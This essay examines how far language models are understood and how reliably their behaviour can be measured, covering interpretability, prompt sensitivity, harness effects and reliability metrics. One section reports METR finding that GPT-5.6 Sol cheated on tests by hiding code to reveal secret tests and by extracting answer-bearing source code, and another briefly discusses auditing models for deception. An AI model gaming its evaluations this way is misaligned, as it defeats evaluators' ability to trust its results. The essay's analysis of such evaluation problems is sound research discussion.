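# Relying on language models without a scientific account of why they work

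## What is known and unknown about how language models work

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People use them to write software, to answer medical questions, and as agents that take actions through other programs over many steps. Developers can write down every step of making a model, but they cannot derive from those steps how it will respond to a new request, and they mostly cannot explain its response afterwards. Anyone who relies on a language model therefore has to ask whether its behaviour can be described reliably at all, and whether relying on it requires understanding how it works internally.

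### How a model is made and run

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies these lists by matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), with some simple non-linear steps in between. The entries in the matrices are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they determine what it computes. The model's final output is an estimate of the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

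The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training corrects them against real text. Take a passage where the next token is "bridge", and say the model gave "bridge" a probability p. The error at that position is −log p, which comes to 1.39 if p was 0.25, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and zero if the model had put everything on "bridge". Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the average error over a batch of text, and the training program nudges every weight downhill:

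new weight = old weight − step size × slope

This is gradient descent. The program repeats it over an enormous quantity of text, and no person chooses any of the final values.

A model trained only to predict text will continue any text plausibly, but it is not yet a useful assistant because it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it again on example conversations. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, calls the outcome autocomplete for the sort of thing a chatbot would say. That is a fair description of training on examples, but it fits less well with reinforcement learning, which developers also use. In reinforcement learning, the model has no existing text to imitate. It produces whole answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well.

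The model's weights stay fixed while it generates text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding program draws one at random from them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose "bridge" has probability 0.6, "road" 0.3 and "tunnel" 0.1. In three runs out of ten the sentence continues with "road", and everything after that builds on "road". A setting called temperature, T, makes the probabilities more or less even. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so at T = 0.5 "bridge" gets about 0.78, "road" 0.20 and "tunnel" 0.02.

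### Four kinds of knowledge

"How does it work?" can ask for at least four different things here, and people know very different amounts about each.

One is the training recipe: the arrangement of the matrices, the data, the error to reduce and the rule for reducing it. Whoever trained the model knows this completely because, as Gyges points out, somebody had to write it out as code or nothing would have run. (Companies keep a good deal of their recipes secret, but that is ignorance of a more ordinary sort.)

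Researchers only partly know why the recipe succeeds. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs. This means that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them from a random start. According to kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in neuroscience and computer science, small networks tend to get stuck in a mediocre solution and large ones less so, but nobody has proved whether the problem disappears as networks grow. kripken adds that nobody fully understands how memorising examples relates to doing well on new ones. Researchers have scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation, and some partial theory of why those formulas hold.

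Researchers have only a partial understanding of what a trained model computes. Suppose a model correctly adds 73 and 37. It might have stored that particular sum, or it might contain a procedure for addition, and the training recipe is compatible with both. Finding out requires mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations cause a network's behaviour. In 2025 Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, reported that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had located over 30 million "features" (internal patterns that match a recognisable concept) in one medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model might hold a billion or more. By his estimates, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's features. Researchers disagree about how tangled the rest is. In October 2026 International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*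 reported that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to build the black-box picture of networks, now considers most neurons readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still counts interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

The fourth kind of knowledge is what a model will do on a new input. The weights, the input and the random draws together more or less determine the output, so one can find out by running the model, but nobody has a shorter way. Gyges observes that no method of reading the training code will reveal which poem a model will write, and that people find out by trial and error. Developers therefore estimate what a model will do. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, describes laboratories testing a model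 much as one would test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. Running the model is not much help to a hospital, though, because the hospital needs to know how the model will answer next month's questions before anyone has asked them.

Knowing how a language model was trained, what computation it performs, or how it behaves tells us surprisingly little about the other two. A developer who knows every detail of the training still has to reverse-engineer the resulting model to learn how it works. A tester could, in principle, predict a model's behaviour very accurately without knowing anything about the computation behind it.

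### "We understand them" and "nobody understands them"

The best-known admission of ignorance is Amodei's statement that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His essay as a whole makes a much narrower claim than this sentence, which on its own seems to cover all four kinds of knowledge. He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose certain words over others. He acknowledges in a footnote that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. So he means that we don't know the computations inside the trained model and can't make the predictions that knowing them would allow.

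Others who build these systems have made similar statements. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who in 2024 thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", and adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have acknowledged as much. Its authors campaign on the dangers of AI and have every reason to collect such quotations. But they also tell a story that is hard to explain away. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded under pressure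 that it wasn't true. (Altman's remark of September 2026, which VandeHei and Allen quote, that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" is about effects on the world. It is no evidence about internals either way.)

By contrast, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call such talk mysticism about a known mechanism. They argue that because people designed these networks, people know their structure, their purpose, and the mathematical function they are trained to approximate. Nor, they argue, does unpredictability make the networks special, since pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control. They suspect that "understanding" remains a vague term because the vagueness helps to sell the product. *A.I. Isn't People*, in the newsletter Today in Tabs, argues more crudely that humanity understands language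 models "perfectly well", because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python.

Almost everything that these critics call known is part of the recipe, which Amodei agrees we know. kripken makes the same diagnosis using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's purpose, the method it uses, and the physical or mathematical details. For neural networks, the purpose and the arithmetic are plain, but the methods are largely unknown. kripken's example is a conventional, hand-written chess program. Someone trying to beat it would benefit from knowing that it looks only three moves ahead, because it would miss a threat that takes four. Knowing that it plays chess, or having access to the machine it runs on, would not help. When developers train a network to play chess, they don't specify such a depth, so they have to investigate the network to find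 one.

Guest and her colleagues offer a partial answer. As kripken quotes them, people do not understand "the data compressed or stored" inside the model. On this view, people are ignorant about the world's text, not about the machine. But compression needs a method. In an example kripken takes from the writer Ted Chiang, a file of a million worked sums shrinks most if the compressor derives the rules of arithmetic and stores those. A program with the rules can do sums that were never in the file. Asking how a model has compressed its data therefore means asking what it computes, and the two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests.

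Nobody can forecast the path of a double pendulum for long, but physicists can still use conservation of energy to prove a limit on how high it will swing, whatever path it takes. Language models have trivial guarantees of this kind, such as that they will output tokens from their vocabulary, but hardly any that a user would care about. Amodei gives the inability to set limits on models' behaviour as a reason why people keep them out of some safety-critical work. Researchers know the equations but have not so far been able to use them to set those limits, so on this point the "nobody understands" side seems right about what matters for reliance.

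Knowing the recipe can also make people overconfident about what happens inside a model. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport correctly says that a trained model is static and generates every word with the same unchanging network, and concludes that it does not plan. But fixed weights don't settle whether a model plans. Amodei reports that researchers who traced a model's computation found it working ahead towards its rhymes while it wrote verse, though whether to call that "planning" is debatable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls Newport's kind of mistake the "Re-description Fallacy": describing a model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication is accurate but doesn't explain what causes its behaviour. Nor, as kripken says, is the fact that nobody knows how models work a reason to think they are conscious.

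### Alchemy and the steam engine

Machine-learning researchers had a version of this argument in 2017, before language models were consumer products. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was criticizing the second kind of knowledge more than the third. He complained that researchers share techniques without knowing why one attempt works and another fails. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he showed that many algorithms carry added features that do nothing, and that many run better without them. He acknowledged that alchemy had produced metallurgy, dyes and glass, and he thought it good enough for a photo-sharing service. But he worried that people were now using it to build systems that govern health care and public debate.

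Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, responded publicly in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the word "alchemy" insulting and, worse, wrong. He wrote that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He also argued that the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because they came with no proof that training would converge and other methods did have proofs. Attacking people for lacking theory risked repeating that mistake, he argued, and was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

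In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches matter because they speed everyone up. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that could teach a newcomer what an expert like LeCun had learned by running more experiments than almost anyone. He was not asking for more mathematics, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." The following year, he and several colleagues proposed specific practices, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

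LeCun's history holds up for the steam engine, the easiest example to check. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt later improved the design, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of the work obtainable from heat until 1824. Computing is an exception, since Alan Turing set out a theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer. But LeCun wrote "almost always", so one exception doesn't refute his claim.

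Still, the steam engine differs from a language model in one respect. Newcomen had no thermodynamics to explain why his engine worked, but he knew fairly well what its parts did, because each had been put there for a purpose. Developers of language models have little of either kind of understanding. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), compares the work to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without any idea how it works. This is presumably what Amodei means when he calls the situation "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". LeCun's examples don't refute him, because they are cases where only the theory was missing.

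LeCun's list also doesn't show whether the early inventions were safe to depend on. Engines came before thermodynamics, which shows that people can invent without theory, but Rahimi never denied that, and it doesn't show how often the engines failed. Thermodynamics wouldn't have shown that either. Carnot studied how much work heat can yield, while whether a boiler bursts depends on iron, rivets and pressure, and boilers kept bursting for decades after he published in 1824. Rahimi's point about health care was about dependence, which LeCun's answer doesn't address. Rahimi's own reply is about teaching and doesn't return to that point.

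### What it takes to characterise a model

Judging whether a model is dependable requires a claim about its behaviour that could turn out false. Characterising a model here means stating how often a behaviour occurs under specified conditions, and with what confidence, so that the claim holds in later use.

In an invented example, a hospital draws 1,000 questions at random from its log of medication queries, gives each to one version of a model along with the hospital's standard instructions, and has pharmacists check the answers. Twelve contain a wrong dose. The hospital can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that this version with these instructions gives a wrong dose in between 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of answers to questions like those in the log. (95 per cent confidence means that if the hospital repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would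 contain the true rate.) The claim is about a behaviour that pharmacists can recognise, and its scope is explicit. If a children's ward starts to use the system, or the supplier swaps in new weights, the claim clearly no longer applies.

The claim "the model is honest", by comparison, gives no conditions and no frequency, so testing could neither establish nor contradict it. It also leaves unclear which behaviour counts as dishonest. Gyges recounts that a model asked how it added two numbers will describe carrying the digits in the usual way, while researchers who traced the computation found a quite different process. The model's account is false, but whether it is a lie depends on what, if anything, the model represents about its own workings, which the claim doesn't address. A usable claim would be much narrower, such as "in at most a stated percentage of tasks of a given type where a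 coding agent has not run the tests on its own program, its final report says that it has."

A claim can have the right form and still be hard to support. Amodei gives the example of deception, where testers are trying to measure a model's tendency to mislead them. He writes that questioning the model is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist: how they answer may reveal something, but the method is obviously unreliable. He proposes examining the model's internals instead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that VandeHei and Allen quote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Both men work for Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability and hopes to profit from it. A wrong dose is easier to detect than deception, because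 a pharmacist can recognise one without knowing anything about how the model produced it.

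## How far a model's score depends on wording, repetition and test set-up

Changing only the layout of a question could once move a language model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying only details that a human reader would ignore: capital letters in a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing, and whether the options carried letters or Roman numerals. For each task they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the spread between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, it reached 76 points. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI then used in ChatGPT, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a wider search over 320 layouts.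 The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training on instructions.

Changing the prompt's layout could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points under one layout, a different layout reversed the result by at least two points about one time in seven. In 76 per cent of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A careful tester could therefore find that one model was better, then find the opposite after changing only the formatting, such as the brackets.

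### How much of this was the scoring

Sclar and her colleagues mostly scored a model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, and counted a success when the correct one ranked highest. This takes little compute, but it can mislead when a model's most likely reply begins "The answer is", because the bare letters A, B and C are then all improbable as the next token and a tester learns little from their order. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring of this kind produced much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. Where they could, they scored the answers both by the usual fixed rule and with a second language model, which saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

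On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the fixed rule gave Google's small Gemma-2 model an accuracy between 25 and 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with so small a deviation cannot have that range, and the intended figure is probably 1.7.) The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the fixed rule could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave nearly the same result, so the variation came from crude rules.

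This is a good reply to the claim that moving a colon can make a model's score collapse, but it doesn't quite show that wording hardly matters. Hua and her colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict stayed the same across the templates for 73 per cent of the questions, and for 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but for more than a quarter of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average barely moves because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly under each of two templates, but only 50 of those are the same questions. A benchmark would report 60 per cent both times, even though 10 questions were answered correctly only under the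 first template and another 10 only under the second.

Some of those changes have more ordinary explanations. Gemma-2, the model they used for GPQA, is small and was probably guessing at many of the questions, and guesses change easily. The researchers also collected only one answer per template, so nobody can tell how many verdicts would have changed if they had asked again in the same words. Whether rigid scoring is a mistake depends on how the model is used. If a hospital's software extracts the dose from a model's reply by matching a fixed pattern, a correct dose in an unexpected format is a system failure that a lenient judge would miss.

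The newest model in that study dates from April 2025, and the best evidence on later models concerns agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models released as late as May 2026. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times as a hurried user might write it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but several lost a good deal on GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. The researchers' explanation is that customer service leaves few valid courses of action, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead an agent to pursue a different search altogether.

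That explanation seems plausible, though scoring may also contribute. GAIA accepts an answer only if it matches the reference almost exactly, while τ-bench compares the final state of a database, which doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its reply. The rewordings also aren't always equivalent to the originals. One printed example starts from a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewording already mentions France and Paris, so the agent has less to work out. In recent models, then, the remaining sensitivity to wording is small on average for short questions, larger for individual answers, and still quite variable from model to model on long, loosely structured tasks.

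### Asking the same thing again

At a temperature of zero, the program that runs a model always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but it often doesn't. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in September 2025, and Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

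The cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 at each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token.

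The usual guess about why the order of additions varies between runs was that a graphics chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. *Notes & Learnings* (2025), a reader's summary of the Thinking Machines post, calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. The Thinking Machines researchers rejected it, because an ordinary run of a language model usually contains no addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. They attributed the variation to the way a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. The size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums, so the number of other people using the server changes the last digits of the probabilities. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, the change can swap their ranking, and the answers from the two runs diverge from there.

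Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to Morph, which promotes its own code-editing model for its repeatable output, all the runs then matched, with about 34 per cent overhead.

Repeatability of this kind helps anyone who has to reproduce a fault, but it doesn't make the answers correct, since a model can give the same wrong dose a thousand times. The guarantee also covers only one exact string of text. If a nurse adds a comma, that is a new request, and the earlier runs don't show how the model will answer it. The practical consequence for the hospital in the earlier example is modest. It can't list the supplier's other customers among the conditions of its claim, so it has to treat the variation they cause as another source of chance and include it in the measured error rate.

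### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model used as an agent works inside a larger program, often called a harness, that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it sees. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The fewer actions the player needs compared with people, the higher the score. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

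| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The set-up also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. In the Standard column, Astra's performance appears to depend heavily on effort, although "none" oddly beats "low". In the other column, effort makes almost no difference.

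OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

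Journalists, including those at TNW, promptly compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so the comparison exaggerated an improvement that was real and still very large.

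Both scores are valid, but for different uses. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because giving everyone the same minimal interface makes companies' results comparable. OpenAI recommends tests that use its own settings because ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, run that way. The second kind of test is more relevant to a person who relies on ChatGPT. A firm that has built its own agent and discards the reasoning between steps has a system closer to the one tested in the first column.

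### Three time horizons for one model

The rule for counting successes can matter as much as the harness. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

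METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

All three rules rely on a guess about how the model would have done if it had tried the task honestly, which nobody observed. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model would have failed, while counting it as a success assumes either that it would have succeeded or that breaking the test is a skill worth measuring. Leaving the attempts out also assumes something, that they resembled the rest, and it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR considers none of the numbers robust. It instead used the benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the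 long-run trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

For someone who wants to use the model, the 11.3 hours seems the most sensible of the three, since a program that merely gets past its tests is no use to the person who asked for it. But that figure depends on METR catching the cheats, and any that it missed went in as successes. METR also believes that the phrasing of the instructions affects how often models cheat, which brings the problem of wording back by another route. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

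### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Testers can run a benchmark perfectly and still get a wrong score if the answer key is wrong. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was markedly higher on the sound tasks. The agents also looked much better at judging whether they would succeed, because the flawed tasks had been marking them as overconfident when they were confident and right. Consistency and robustness did not improve as dependably, which makes sense because both measures compare an agent with itself, and a wrong key tends to be wrong on every run.

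Making sure a benchmark's answer key is correct is easier than establishing whether its tasks represent the ability it is named for. ARC Prize presents ARC-AGI-3 as a test of "agentic intelligence", and before the launch it expected that machines would need many more actions than people even after they had learned to solve the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize doesn't conclude that Astra is as generally intelligent as a person, and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, while the real world mostly doesn't. That is fair, but it means that an almost perfect score supports a claim about games of this type and doesn't settle whether a model has agentic intelligence. The hospital's test was much less ambitious, but it had the advantage of using questions from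 the hospital's own log.

### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Two agents can both score 50 per cent on a benchmark but differ in how predictable they are. An erratic agent has an even chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, while a steady agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Users can learn which tasks to give the steady agent, but they can't do this with the erratic one. If each agent tries every task five times, the erratic agent succeeds at least once on about 97 per cent of the tasks and all five times on only about 3 per cent. For the steady agent, both figures are 50 per cent.

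Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, propose a set of measures for differences like this one. They surveyed how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other dangerous fields assess a system, and settled on four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The main measure of consistency uses p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a given task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

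For the erratic agent, p is 0.5 on every task, so 2p − 1 is 0 and the score is 0. For the steady agent, p is either 1 or 0, so 2p − 1 is either 1 or −1, and squaring either gives a score of 1. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The score measures only repeatability, so an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

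In their experiments each agent attempted each task only five times, which inflates its measured consistency. An agent that is equally likely to succeed or fail on each run has a true consistency of zero, but its observed success rate over five runs scatters around 0.5, so its measured consistency would average 0.2. If runs are independent, a true consistency C is measured on average as C + (1 − C)/5, so a measured 0.5 means a true value of about 0.38. This inflation does not change how the agents rank.

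The dimension's other two measures are trajectory consistency and resource consistency. Trajectory consistency compares the mix and order of an agent's actions across runs. Resource consistency falls as cost and time vary more across runs. To calculate it, the testers divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, average the results, and raise e to the negative of that average. The table gives the scores for the four dimensions.

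| Dimension | What the testers record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions and costs over five runs | Average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | Average of the three ratios, each capped at 1 |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence c, and the result y (1 for success, 0 for failure) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
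| Safety | Broken rules, and how serious each breach was | 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of those breaches) |

An agent whose accuracy falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent when the prompt is reworded gets a prompt ratio of 0.75. In the predictability score, an agent that states 90 per cent confidence adds 0.81 to the errors being averaged if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. For safety, GPT-4o judges the severity of breaches on a scale from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for the worst. Overall reliability is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and his colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide catastrophic behaviour by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

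They applied all this to 15 models released from March 2024 to May 2026: six from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, two settings of GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). The benchmarks were the 26 sound airline tasks of τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA. The GAIA tasks require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code, and people typically score above 90 per cent on them.

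Accuracy climbed steadily over those two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to pick the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. An earlier post on the preprint, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, put outcome consistency between 30 and 75 per cent, but the published version acknowledges a mistake in the preprint's calculation, so that range may have changed. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, improved noticeably, above all in Claude models. Agents also got better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures on τ-bench, but on GAIA this ability stagnated and in some recent models got worse. An agent that is well calibrated but lacks this ability may correctly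 put its success rate at 70 per cent without being able to tell which tasks it will get right. Safety clearly improved, and the most common remaining breaches were wrong charges and refunds.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. The overall score supports this less strongly than the separate measures do, partly because of the weights used to calculate it.

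Outcome consistency, which is probably what most people mean by reliability, makes up one ninth of the total. The ratios for faulty tools and changed data formats together make up two ninths, but they were close to 1 for most of the models, so they had little room to rise. In the fault test, the test program disrupts one tool call in five. If it ran as the paper's printed code describes, it would then retry the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three retries would fail about one time in ten, so the agent would meet a fault in only about 2 per cent of its calls. A high score therefore shows little about how the agent copes when its tools break.

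The total excludes safety, where progress was clearest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consistency goes from 0.60 to 0.62 between an old model and a new one, predictability from 0.60 to 0.75, robustness from 0.90 to 0.92, and safety from 0.62 to 0.95. The official score rises from 0.70 to 0.76. With safety as an equal fourth part, it would rise from 0.68 to 0.81. The reason for excluding safety is good, but doing so makes the improvement look smaller. A user who cared only about getting the same result twice could object, on the contrary, that the total makes agents look better than they are.

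Accuracy also affects the measures, although the paper describes them as independent of it. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is zero at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.64 at 90 per cent. Accuracy affects predictability in a similar way. An agent that reports its own average success rate on every task scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right nine times in ten, even though its reports don't distinguish one task from another. For agents that start above 50 per cent, better accuracy therefore raises the reliability score, so a score that stays flat as accuracy improves is worse than it looks. Below 50 per cent, better accuracy can lower the score, because a weak model that fails almost everything is very consistent and a better model that occasionally succeeds is less so. Rabanser and his colleagues suspect this happens on the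 hardest GAIA tasks. It might also explain part of their finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones, which they attribute to large models having more ways to solve a problem.

The settings also differed between old and new models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the makers of reasoning models don't let users set it, so those models ran on their defaults. Most of the oldest models therefore ran without random sampling, while several of the newer ones probably ran with it, which would lower the newer group's consistency. OpenAI's models also ran through its older Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI advises against because it can lose a model's reasoning between steps. The results can still describe what a user with those settings would get, but it is risky to attribute the trend to the models alone.

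The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy has a more basic problem. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but ten points on one scale aren't necessarily equivalent to ten points on the other, so comparing slopes shows little about which has advanced further. The results still support a narrower finding that doesn't depend on how the reliability score is weighted. In these set-ups, agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and on open-ended tasks their confidence was a poor guide to which attempts had failed. Rabanser and his colleagues concede that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That seems right for the two benchmarks they used, though they didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

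Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that for a general-purpose agent nobody can yet say what counts as a failure, which requests will arrive, or what the conditions are, so they offer provisional measures. That argument is strong for an agent working freely on the web but much weaker for the hospital, which knows what a wrong dose is, has a log of the questions its staff ask, and can keep the model and instructions fixed. The hospital could run each question five times and report how often the answers disagree. It would still have trouble measuring the rarest and worst errors, as would the Princeton group, which ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 conversations per model.

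## What a finite test can say about rare behaviour

Suppose that none of the twelve wrong doses in the hospital's test of 1,000 answers would have killed a patient. The model might still recommend a lethal dose one day, but the test does limit how often it can be doing so. If the model recommends one with probability p on each question, independently of the others, then n questions turn up no lethal dose with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a result would happen only one time in twenty:

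(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. The hospital's limit is therefore 3 in 1,000. If its staff ask 500 questions a day, the clean result is compatible with a lethal recommendation on most days.

With 3,000 clean tests, a developer can claim a failure rate under 1 in 1,000. A fault that occurs once in a million messages would escape such a test 99.7 per cent of the time, and would then appear about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages. These are realistic magnitudes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. To support "under 1 in a million" by counting alone, a developer needs 3 million clean tests, and somebody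 has to judge every answer. (Makers of driverless cars and aircraft face the same arithmetic with miles and flight hours.)

### When the tests don't resemble use

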